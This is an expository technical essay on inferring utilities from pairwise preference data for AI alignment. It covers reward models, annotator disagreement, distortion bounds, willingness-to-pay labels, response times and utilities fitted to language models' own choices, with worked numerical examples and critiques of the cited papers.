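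Economists have used choice frequencies in this way to compare neural networks. In *Logit neural-network utility*, Hsieh, Ke and colleagues (2025) fitted networks to the proportion of people who chose each of two lotteries. They built in simple components for known patterns, such as the extra appeal of a guaranteed prize, and these improved predictions for lotteries not used in the fitting. The best network also predicted choices better than a standard expected utility model, mainly for lotteries with both gains and losses. The assumed structure therefore carried information about preferences, and the data could have shown that it did not.

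When researchers know the true utilities, they can check the fitted gaps directly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Pearson distance correlation, which correlates the true and fitted distances across random pairs of options, ignoring which option is better. It is 1 when the gaps are right up to a change of unit, and the paper interprets a value clearly above 0 as evidence that a model has learned something about strength. But the order alone can produce such a value. If the true utilities of the four responses are 0, 1, 2 and 10, the equal steps of a free table score 0.74, because the distance from A to D must exceed the distance from A to B under any spacing. A fair test would therefore compare a reward model's score with the score for equal steps rather than with 0.

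Their own method adds response times to the comparisons, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. It ranks comparisons by response time within groups, such as the answers of one annotator, and fits rewards whose gaps follow that ranking. In simulations with known utilities, it matched a standard Bradley–Terry model using 61 to 83 percent as much data. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so the gain came from the response times and not from the form of the loss.

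Real preference datasets contain no true utilities, so a developer can only check the learned utilities against win rates. Where the win rates match the predicted gaps, the developer has some reason to rely on smoothness for similar responses. But reinforcement learning can lead the policy to produce responses unlike any that annotators compared, and the spacing of their utilities depends on the features, the output layer and the pretraining.

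## Annotators who disagree

Preference datasets usually pool the answers of many people, and a reward model trained on them gives each response the same score for everyone. That score may not follow the response's average utility across annotators, because pooled answers can fail to show even which of two responses has the higher average.

Suppose everyone's utility for response A is about 0.48 higher than for response B, and everyone chooses with logistic noise. A then wins 61.9 percent of comparisons. A wins just as often if 70 percent of people prefer it by 2 and the other 30 percent prefer B by 5, because the first group chooses A 88 percent of the time and the second almost never does. But the average gap in the second case is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1, so B has the higher average utility.

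This happens because the logistic curve flattens as gaps grow. If the minority preferred B by 10 instead of 5, A's win rate would fall only from 61.9 to 61.7 percent, while the average gap would fall from −0.1 to −1.6. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a starker case, in which 70 percent of people prefer A by 1. A then wins more than 51 percent of comparisons, however strongly the other 30 percent prefer B. According to Halpern and colleagues, pooled win rates reliably show which response has the higher average utility only if the link function is linear.

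### What a pooled fit ranks

If each response has its own free parameter, a Bradley–Terry model fit to pooled answers ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn rival. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century.

The proof is short. Let P(x, z) be the share of people who prefer x to z, and suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair from the same distribution. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one reward makes no difference. Setting the derivative with respect to r(x) to zero gives

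E[F(r(x) − r(z))] = E[P(x, z)]

where F is the logistic curve and E averages over the rivals z. The right-hand side is the Borda score of x. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(x), and it is the same function for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

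The result depends on which responses the developer chooses to compare. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 15 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, B, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C 75 percent, an average of 57.5 percent, so the fit puts A first. If the developer then adds a paraphrase of C that does exactly as well as C against A and B, the annotators' rankings of the original three don't change and A's average stays at 60 percent, but B's average rises to 63.3 percent and the fit puts B first.

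Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. As a remedy, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proposed weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response. C and its paraphrase would then split the weight of one response, and A would rank first again. This method needs a good measure of similarity, and it assumes that people treat nearly identical responses nearly alike.

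Developers often reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's choice before fitting. Responses then rank by how many others they beat by majority, which also keeps A first here. But this discards the size of each majority, the only evidence in the data about strength of preference.

### How much average utility can be lost

Even if the data can't identify the best response, a method might still guarantee a fairly good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion, the highest average utility available divided by the average utility of what the method chooses, in the worst case. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers x to y with probability

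F(η·(u(x) − u(y)))

The noise parameter η is the same for everyone, and a higher value means more consistent answers. If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

when there are many responses, even with unlimited people. The table converts η into the chance that someone picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0.

| Chance of picking the better response | η | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for choosing the top Borda score |
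|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 | 2.68 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

Gölz and colleagues use the 99 percent row as their example. A distortion of 2.34 means the chosen response has at least 43 percent of the highest possible average utility. More consistent annotators make the guarantee worse, because their answers show less about how strongly they feel.

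An example close to the worst case shows where the loss comes from. Suppose η is 4.6, and 18.7 percent of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The rest give A 0 and every other response 0.1. People then split evenly on every pair. A has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but nothing in the pooled answers distinguishes A from the other responses, so when there are many responses, any method will probably choose one of the others.

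These ratios depend on where zero is. Adding 1 to every utility in the example would change nobody's answers, but the averages would become 1.19 and 1.08, a ratio of only 1.10. A distortion of 2.34 is therefore alarming only if a utility of 0 means that a response is worth nothing.

Nash learning, which looks for the same kind of equilibrium policy as online IPO, achieves the lowest possible distortion. This still holds when the developer limits how far the policy can move from the base model, as long as the policy is compared only with others within that limit.

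Reward models can do much worse under such a limit. Suppose 96 percent of people give A, B and C utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, and 4 percent give them 0, 1 and 0. With η at 4.6, B beats C 4.9 percent of the time, and A beats C 4.4 percent of the time. If 98 percent of the sampled responses are C, these comparisons largely determine the fitted rewards, and B gets a higher reward than A. This does no harm if the policy can choose C, but if the base model almost never writes C and the limit prevents the policy from producing it often, training favours B, with an average utility of 0.04, over A, with 0.19. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with η.

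This example depends on the mismatch between the sampled responses and the base model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse reinforcement learning with a cap on extreme rewards. They find that when the compared responses are drawn from the base model, distortion grows only in proportion to η, as it does for the best possible method. This gives developers a good reason to collect comparisons on responses that the base model writes.

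Knowing something about each user also helps. If half of users give two responses utilities of 1 and 0 and the other half give them 0 and 1, no single policy can average more than 0.5, but choosing the response by group can raise the average to 1. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the Nash guarantee to many overlapping groups at once, still with one comparison per person. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and using the ratings to measure utility. In the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures depend on counting one person's rating of 7 as the same utility as another's.

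### Two comparisons per person

Asking each person a second question shows how answers from the same person are correlated. In the opening example, suppose everyone compares A and B twice, with independent errors. Then 38 percent of people choose A both times if everyone has the same gap of 0.48, but 54 percent do if the population is split between gaps of 2 and −5. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of which answers came from the same person, which many preference datasets don't keep.

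A second question still barely distinguishes a gap of −5 from one of −10, so a general result needs further assumptions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the analyst can find two responses that differ in any chosen direction. It also scales each person's vector of weights to length 1, so no minority can have stronger preferences overall than everyone else.

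Under these conditions, one comparison per person is enough to find the average weights, and so the response with the highest average utility. The analyst picks a random direction for each comparison and records the answer as an arrow from the rejected response's features to the preferred one's. For any one person, the parts of these arrows perpendicular to that person's weights cancel on average, leaving a fixed multiple of the weights. The multiple is the same for everyone because all the lists of weights have the same length, so averaging the arrows across people gives the average weights.

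One comparison per person can't show how much people disagree. Suppose that in one population, half of people want longer responses, half want shorter ones, and no one cares about formality. In another, half want formal responses, half want informal ones, and no one cares about length. Any single comparison splits both populations evenly, but two comparisons per person can distinguish them. Each person could compare the same short response with two much longer ones, one slightly more formal and the other slightly less formal. Everyone in the first population would prefer the longer response both times or neither time, while everyone in the second would prefer it exactly once.

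Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. A developer could then avoid responses that most people like but a minority hates. Asking each person one question, whether they strongly prefer one response to the other, is also enough for almost any cutoff for "strongly", if the analyst can control how much the responses differ and the cutoff is the same for everyone.

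### Best-of-three questions

Another option is to ask people to choose the best of three responses, which can show how their tastes are related when pairwise win rates can't. Suppose A, B and C have the same average utility, and each pair splits people evenly. If people's tastes for the three are unrelated, each is the favourite of about a third of people. If the people who like A are almost exactly the people who like B, C is the favourite of about half, and A and B share the other half.

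*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution across people. Then the win rate between two options reveals only their average utility gap divided by the spread of that gap across people, so infinitely many combinations of averages, spreads and correlations fit the same pairwise win rates. Adding best-of-three answers gives the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three options. These shares determine all the averages and correlations, up to a common zero and unit.

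The number of answers needed grows with the square of the number of options and with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that this is close to the best possible. But their guarantee also requires every ranking of every three options to occur with at least some minimum frequency. Halving that minimum multiplies the required number of answers by about 17 million, so the formula is of little use for planning a survey.

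### When the majority is right

Ordinary pairwise data are enough to rank responses by average utility if disagreement is symmetric. Disagreement is symmetric if, for any two responses, the difference in utility between them is above its average by a given amount for as many people as it is below by that amount. When the average difference is zero, each response therefore wins half the time. Shifting everyone's difference by the same amount in favor of one response raises that response's win rate, so the response with the higher average utility wins more than half of comparisons.

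Aouad and colleagues use this in their sign estimator, which applies the fewest-reversals method to the pooled answers. With linear utilities, it recovers the relative weights of the features but not their scale. Halving the error takes about eight times as many answers. Because an exact search is again impractical, they minimise a smooth approximation to the number of reversals.

The usual logistic fit can be wrong even when disagreement is symmetric, because it gives less weight to people with consistent preferences. When differences in features follow a normal distribution, Aouad and colleagues show that each person's utility weights count in proportion to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the person's chance of choosing the first response. As someone's preferences get stronger, their influence levels off, because their larger utilities offset the smaller weight. If their utility gaps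 have a standard deviation of 1, making all their preferences ten times as strong multiplies their influence by only 1.9. Aouad and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that people with extremely strong preferences have no effect on the fit.

They tested both methods on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's survey answers. For 43,834 pairs of responses, a language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one to the other. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights was 63 degrees for the logistic fit and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The logistic fit ranked about 12 percent of pairs differently from the true average, compared with 8 percent for the sign estimator. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry condition exactly, so the sign estimator tolerates some departure from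 it. It would still fail in the opening example, where 70 percent of people prefer A but B has the higher average utility.

### Comparing one person's unit with another's

All these averages assume that a utility gap of 1 means the same for everyone. Suppose Ann picks A over B 95 percent of the time, while Ben and Carl each pick B over A 73 percent of the time. If all three have the same amount of noise, Ann's gap is 3 in favour of A and the others' gaps are 1 each in favour of B, so A has the higher total. But Ann may be more careful. If her noise is a third as large as the others', her gap is also 1, and B has the higher total.

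Asking more questions can't settle this, because multiplying Ann's utilities and her noise by the same number changes none of her answers, whether she compares pairs, chooses the best of three or answers the same question a thousand times. Choices between gambles don't help either, because they don't determine the zero or unit of each person's utility scale.

Researchers therefore assume a common unit. Gölz and colleagues and Brodkey and colleagues give everyone the same noise parameter, while Ge and colleagues give everyone weights of the same length. Different assumptions can lead to different decisions. Equal noise favours A in the example, but setting each person's gap between their better and worse option to 1 favours B by two to one. In the best-of-three model, the common unit comes from assuming that utilities are normally distributed across the population. Making one group's utilities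 ten times as large would leave that group's choices unchanged, but the population's utilities would generally no longer be normally distributed.

Aouad and colleagues justify maximising average utility by citing Harsanyi's theorem, but the theorem does not determine the weights on different people's utilities. Giving Ann, Ben and Carl equal weights has a definite meaning only once someone has decided how to compare their units of utility. That decision requires a judgement about whose gains matter more, or evidence about their lives beyond their choices.

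## Asking people what an improvement is worth

Even if all annotators shared one set of preferences, a developer would still have to decide which improvements matter most. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while model B gives slightly better-written answers to two other questions. Annotators who compare the answers prompt by prompt give B two wins and A one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a similar example in which the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements 0.2, so A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers should ask annotators how much each improvement is worth.

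### An impossibility theorem and its scope

Suppose each entry in a dataset records only which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always use such a dataset to pick the most preferred model from a given set, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

The proof needs only two prompts and two models. Model A gives the better response to the first prompt, and model B gives the better response to the second. Ann prefers A because she cares more about the first prompt, and Ben prefers B because he cares more about the second. They agree on which response to each prompt is better, so their datasets are identical. An algorithm that picks a model from the data must therefore pick the same one for both of them, and it will be wrong for one of them.

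The theorem matters only when improving one answer means making another worse. If some available model gives the best response to every prompt, within-prompt comparisons are enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum offer evidence that real training involves trade-offs. They tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with DPO, and the loss on 27 percent of them ended up higher than at the start, though a different training run might have avoided this.

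The theorem also assumes that the answers contain no errors. If annotators make mistakes, and the same link function applies to every prompt, win rates measure the gaps in utility between responses in a unit that all prompts share. Whitfill and Slocum reply that win rates are a poor guide to importance. Annotators almost always prefer a response with an obvious spelling mistake corrected to the original, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as about equally large. The examples of back pain and the missing toe raised the same problem for disability weights. A dataset with one label per pair also contains no win rates for individual pairs.

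The most important limit is that each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Choices between whole models, which are lotteries over responses, can reveal more. In their appendix, Whitfill and Slocum show that if preferences over models satisfy the axioms of the expected utility theorem, some reward function ranks the models by total expected reward. These preferences determine the reward function except for a single unit shared by all prompts and a separate zero point for each prompt. The zero points don't affect any choice between models.

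Ordinal answers can therefore be enough if the questions compare improvements across different prompts. An analyst could offer a choice between a model that always corrects the spelling mistake and one that corrects the medical error with probability p. Someone who is indifferent when p is 0.002 values the medical correction 500 times as much as the spelling correction. Gambles between responses to a single prompt would not work, because Ann and Ben could agree about all of those too. Each prompt would then have its own unit of utility, with no way to convert between them.

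Whitfill and Slocum's subtitle, *Why Alignment Needs Cardinal Human Feedback*, therefore goes further than their theorem, which only rules out learning about trade-offs between prompts from comparisons that each involve a single prompt. They point out that comparing two complete models might take a person weeks. But comparing two models that differ on only a few prompts is quick, and they do this in one of their experiments.

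### Turning payments into rewards

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. At any higher price, the labeller should prefer to keep the money and accept the worse response. Suppes and Winet had proposed comparing such payments to see which of two differences is larger. Whitfill and Slocum go further and treat the payment, w, as the size of the difference. They fit a reward model by minimising

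(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

They also train a policy directly, in a method they call cardinal direct preference optimisation, or CDPO. If h is again the log of how much the policy has raised the better response's probability relative to the worse one's, the loss on a comparison is

(βh − w)²

This is the IPO loss with a different target for h, apart from a constant factor. IPO sets the target at 1/(2β) for every pair, while CDPO sets it at w/β, so a larger payment produces a larger change in the policy.

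Squared error also makes the fit follow the average payment. In the earlier example, 70 percent of people prefer A by 2 and 30 percent prefer B by 5, and pooled comparisons put A ahead. If people's payments matched those numbers, the average would put B ahead by 0.1, and so would the fit.

The dataset contains more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, earned about $15 an hour. They reported that giving an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing a response. Only one person labelled each training example. On a small separate set, the labellers agreed about 67 percent of the time.

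Some of the amounts look sensible. One labeller valued replacing the error message "#NAME?" with a proper answer about data structures at 6.34. Another pair, in which both responses explained the term "nuclear family" but one was more formal and informative, received 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum also present the distribution of amounts as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because the distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. But the model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two responses. It assumes nothing about how the difference in utility varies from one pair of responses to another, so this distribution is not a test of it.

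### What the experiments found

The table compares CDPO with DPO, which used only the direction of each preference.

| Measure | CDPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the preferred model, 401 trials | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| Chose the preferred model, 48 trials where the methods disagreed | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| Ranked held-out pairs as the labeller did | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| The same, weighting pairs by willingness to pay | 56.7% | 52.8% |
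| The same, for differences of substance | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| The same, for differences of style | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 5.9% | 3.8% |

The experiment with 401 trials is the most direct test. Labellers compared responses to three prompts and said how much each improvement was worth. They also chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. The experiment tested whether the stated amounts predicted the choice of model better than knowing only which responses the labellers preferred.

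In the 48 disagreements, CDPO was right 44 times and DPO 16 times. The total exceeds 48 because both answers counted as right when the labeller was indifferent, which must have happened in 12 trials. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times. This is good evidence that stated amounts contain information about trade-offs that the direction of preference does not. However, Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so part of CDPO's advantage may be luck.

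Another experiment measured how useful perfect information about preference strength would be. A reward model stood in for the human labellers, giving CDPO the exact reward gap for each pair and DPO only its sign. CDPO's improvement in average reward over the starting model was 50 percent larger than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Human labellers can't supply exact gaps, so the benefit from their answers is likely to be smaller.

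The remaining rows of the table come from training on the human labels and are much weaker evidence. Both methods ranked held-out pairs barely better than chance. CDPO did better on pairs with larger payments and worse on differences of style, as we would expect if it concentrated on important improvements. But the results depended heavily on β, which was 0.1 in the table. With β at 0.01, CDPO's unweighted accuracy was 65 percent and DPO's was 50. With β at 0.25, both were right only 34 percent of the time.

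Arena-Hard measures how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. CDPO's win rate was 2.1 percentage points higher than DPO's, a relative increase of about 55 percent, but both lost more than nine times out of ten. The original version of the benchmark has 500 prompts, so the difference amounts to about ten prompts. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

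### Can payments measure utility?

Nobody in the study paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly. If labellers exaggerated every amount by the same factor, only the unit would change. Exaggerating some improvements more than others would distort their relative values. For example, someone might exaggerate the value of a safer answer by naming $50 because that seems responsible, but honestly name $1 for a clearer one.

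Treating payments as utility differences also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller. This is nearly true for small sums. Suppose someone has $10,000 and the utility of money is logarithmic. Paying $5 then lowers their utility almost exactly five times as much as paying $1, but paying $5,000 lowers it about 6,900 times as much, rather than 5,000 times. Payments would therefore understate the value of an improvement worth a large share of someone's wealth, such as avoiding a medical error that could kill them.

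Labellers also differ in wealth, so a rich one may offer $20 for an improvement and a poorer one only $2, even if both value it equally. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This also helps reconcile labels given in dollars with those given relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

Dividing by the standard deviation can remove real differences as well. Suppose one labeller sees medical questions and offers $10, $20 and $30 for three corrections, while another sees small talk and offers $1, $2 and $3. After the division, the two sets of numbers are identical, so the medical corrections count no more than the small-talk corrections. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would make such an uneven split of topics unlikely in a large dataset.

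Whitfill and Slocum justify the division by their theorem that the unit of reward is arbitrary, but that theorem requires any change of unit to be the same for all labellers. Their better defence is that they treat the labellers as stand-ins for a single developer, so differences in unit between labellers are measurement errors to remove. If a developer instead wanted to maximise the average utility of many users, giving everyone's payments the same spread would be a decision about how much each person's gains count.

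### Response times

Another way to learn about strength is to record how long people take to answer, since stronger preferences usually produce faster choices. The standard account in psychology is the drift-diffusion model, in which someone choosing between x and y gathers noisy evidence until it clearly favours one of them. After time t, the evidence is

v·t + B(t)

where v = u(x) − u(y) and B(t) is a continuous random walk. The person chooses x when the evidence reaches b and y when it reaches −b. A higher barrier b means a more cautious person, who takes longer and makes fewer mistakes.

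The win probability in this model is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−2bv)

which is the Bradley–Terry model with a different unit. The average time to reach a decision is

average time = b · (P(x over y) − P(y over x)) / v

or b² when the options are equally good. An analyst who knows b can therefore find the utility gap v from the win rates and the average time. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this relation to train reward models. The table shows what their error formulas imply for a single pair when b is 1.

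| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time | Answers without times that are as informative as one with its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 34 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 1,100 |

Response times add nothing when the options are equally good, but they help a lot when the gap between them is large. If someone answers 20 questions about a gap of 3 and 20 about a gap of 5, both sets of answers will probably be unanimous, so the choices won't show which gap is larger. The average response times will usually differ enough to show it.

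Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The choices barely show which products a customer came close to buying, but the time taken to skip them might. Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three existing studies and used it to simulate further answers. Using response times made it easier to find each simulated person's favourite option. Sawarni and colleagues also found that using response times lowered errors on a dataset of generated images, with simulated choices and times. Both tests show that the methods work when people follow the model, but they don't establish how closely real people follow it.

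### Using times without a link function

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) assumes much less. It starts from the fact that, if the noise can have any shape, win rates are not enough to tell even which option has the higher average utility. In the paper's example, someone chooses between $1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of $20. Their taste for risk varies from day to day, and they take the sure dollar 60 percent of the time. But they tend to have a stronger preference on the days they favor the gamble, so the gamble's average utility is slightly higher.

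Response times can help if larger differences in utility always produce faster answers. Suppose that, within every time limit, people choose x at least as often as y. Then, for any given amount, the utility of x exceeds that of y by at least that amount at least as often as the reverse. The average utility of x must therefore be at least as high as that of y, whatever the shape of the noise. In the example with the gamble, the fastest answers all favour the gamble, but most answers favour the sure dollar. Neither option meets the condition, so the analyst draws no conclusion instead of a wrong one.

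This result concerns only the order of two options, but response times can also show which of two gaps is larger if the noise is symmetric. Suppose z beats x 80 percent of the time, and the average gap is v. By symmetry, the gap at the moment of choice exceeds 2v as often as it falls below zero, which is 20 percent of the time. Those cases are the fastest quarter of the choices of z. The slowest time in that quarter is therefore the time a person takes to choose when the gap is exactly 2v.

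An analyst can calculate the same kind of cut-off for z against y, using the fraction (1 − p)/p of the choices of z, where p is the rate at which z wins. The pair with the shorter cut-off time has the larger utility gap. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues emphasise that a shorter average or median time does not guarantee a larger gap. The method orders the gaps without assuming that the noise is the same for every pair. But finding their sizes requires knowing how decision time depends on the utility difference, just as finding them from win rates requires knowing the link function.

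### Times from people who disagree

Under the drift-diffusion model, decision times can also distinguish populations whose pooled choices look the same. In the earlier example of a population split 70 to 30, A wins about 62 percent of comparisons, as it would if everyone preferred it by 0.48. When b is one half, which gives the usual Bradley–Terry curve, the average decision time is 0.16 in the split population and 0.25 in the one where everyone agrees.

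Applying the formula for one person to the pooled answers would still give the wrong result. In the divided population, it puts A ahead by 0.73, although B is ahead by 0.1 on average. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by converting each answer into its own estimate of the gap. The estimate is a function of the response time, with a plus sign if the person chose A and a minus sign if they chose B, and its average equals that person's true gap. Averaging these estimates across people gives the average gap, even if each person answers only once and remains anonymous. They also show how to estimate b from the fastest answers if b is the same for everyone.

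They tested whether the method could recover the average weights that people put on money and delay, using 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. With 5,000 answers, the estimated weights were about 4 degrees from the target direction, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for the Bradley–Terry fit. The improvement is small in absolute terms, and the target itself may not be exactly right because it came from Bradley–Terry fits to each person's choices.

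*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves a related result for models that must adapt to new people from a few examples. Binary choices are not enough for this in general, but adding response times removes the limitation. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the use of response times to other models of how people decide.

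Response times on their own do not let us compare one person's utility with another's. If we multiply a person's utilities, noise and barrier by ten, the evidence reaches the barrier at the same moment and on the same side, so their choices and response times stay the same. Echenique and colleagues get a common unit by assuming that everyone has the same noise and the same barrier. If some people are more cautious, and so have a higher barrier, the estimated average can be wrong.

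### When slow answers have other causes

In real labelling work, response time can be a poor guide to the strength of a preference. Kaufmann and colleagues tested their method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses. Response times did not help, although they had helped in simulations. The workers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several aspects of the responses and explain their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice itself. Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention can also vary, and a worker who stops to answer the phone will appear nearly indifferent.

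Other signs of preference strength gave mixed results on the same data. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the workers' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using the level of agreement among four workers raised it by 3.0 points. But the benchmark tests whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, so these gains don't show that the gaps between rewards became more accurate. Agreement also can't distinguish the spelling correction from the medical one, because nearly everyone agrees about both.

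Response times could even put those two improvements in the wrong order. A labeller may notice a spelling mistake in a second but need several minutes to check the dose of a drug. Under the drift-diffusion model, the quicker answer would imply the stronger preference. But if asked what each correction was worth, the labeller would probably offer far more for the right dose.

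## Utilities fitted to the choices of language models

Language models can answer far more comparisons than paid labellers, so researchers have begun fitting utilities to the models' choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. The model had to reply with only "A" or "B".

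Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of the 500 outcomes. They began with a random set in which each outcome appeared twice and fitted utilities to the answers. They then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had close fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. They showed each model every chosen pair 20 times, ten in each order, for about 179,000 answers per model. Sorting 500 outcomes takes at least 3,768 answers even if none contains an error, so most of the answers serve to measure how consistent the model's choices are.

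### A separate variance for each outcome

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a version of the Thurstone model in which every outcome has its own mean utility, μ, and its own variance, σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

A large variance means that answers about an outcome are erratic. Suppose Z has a standard deviation of 1, and X and Y each beat Z 84 percent of the time. If X also has a standard deviation of 1, it is 1.4 units above Z. If Y has a standard deviation of 3, it is 3.2 units above Z. Comparisons with other outcomes can reveal this difference. Against an outcome 2 units above Z with a standard deviation of 1, X would win 34 percent of the time and Y 64 percent.

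Three options give too few comparisons for this to work. Once the zero and unit are fixed, the model still has four free numbers and only three win rates to fit. In the earlier example, B beats A 70 percent of the time and C beats B 90 percent of the time. Suppose C beats A 96.5 percent of the time, as the Thurstone model with constant noise predicts. If A is at 0 and C is at 1, that model places B at 0.29, but when the variances are free, any value from 0.17 to 0.38 fits all three rates exactly.

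Larger sets of options don't have this problem. Five options give ten win rates for eight free numbers, and 500 outcomes with 8,965 compared pairs give 8,965 win rates for 998 free numbers. The comparisons should therefore identify cardinal utility, provided the noise is normal and independent and enough of the win rates lie strictly between 0 and 1. If a model picks the same outcome 20 times out of 20, the true win rate could be anything above about 86 percent, so the size of the utility gap stays uncertain.

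Giving each outcome its own variance also can't represent a pair that is unusually easy to compare. A model will nearly always choose saving 100 people in a country over saving 10 in the same country, even if its choices between countries are erratic. Disability weights had the same problem when back pain was compared with back pain plus a missing toe.

### Cycles and predictions

Among the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent when choices are made by coin flip. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the fitted utilities predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0 percent of held-out pairs. The same procedure reached 50.3 percent on simulated random answers. Across the models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

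This is good evidence that the more capable models' choices follow an order. As with reward models, this kind of accuracy is weak evidence about the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

Utilities can also fit well because many of the comparisons are easy. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to a newer model, GPT-5.1, using all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios. The fitted utilities predicted 92.79 percent of choices, and 99.78 percent of triples were free of cycles. But the scenarios were divided equally into those that followed a teaching principle, those that were neutral towards it and those that contradicted it. A model that always preferred the first group to the second and the second to the third, but chose at random within each group, would have about 97.3 percent of triples free of cycles. Utilities that distinguished only the three groups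 would predict about 84 percent of its choices. GPT-5.1 exceeded both figures, so its choices had some order within the groups too. Random answers are still too weak a baseline, since a model with no consistent preferences within the groups would also score far above them.

### Does the scale from noise agree with the scale from risk?

Lotteries provide a much better test of the gaps between utilities. If a model maximises expected utility, an even chance of A or B should have a utility halfway between theirs. Suppose the utilities fitted to noisy choices are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for the lottery. Squaring them would preserve every ranking, but the lottery's utility would fall to 0.25 while the average of A and B stayed at 0.5. If the fitted utilities match the expected utilities on a rich enough set of lotteries, only their zero and unit can still be changed.

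Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery from comparisons with other outcomes, as they did for outcomes without risk. They then calculated each lottery's expected utility from its prizes and took the average absolute difference between the two values. This error was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.87). On the published chart, it falls from about 1 for the weakest models to about 0.3 for the strongest.

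Whether 0.3 is small depends on how spread out the utilities are. The fitted utilities ran from roughly −3 to 3, so suppose they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average error for several ways of valuing a lottery, where each lottery is an even chance of two randomly drawn outcomes.

| How the model values the lottery | Average error |
|---|---|
| At its expected utility | 0 |
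| At a random point between its two prizes | 0.28 |
| As equal to its worse prize | 0.56 |
| At a utility unrelated to its prizes | 0.98 |

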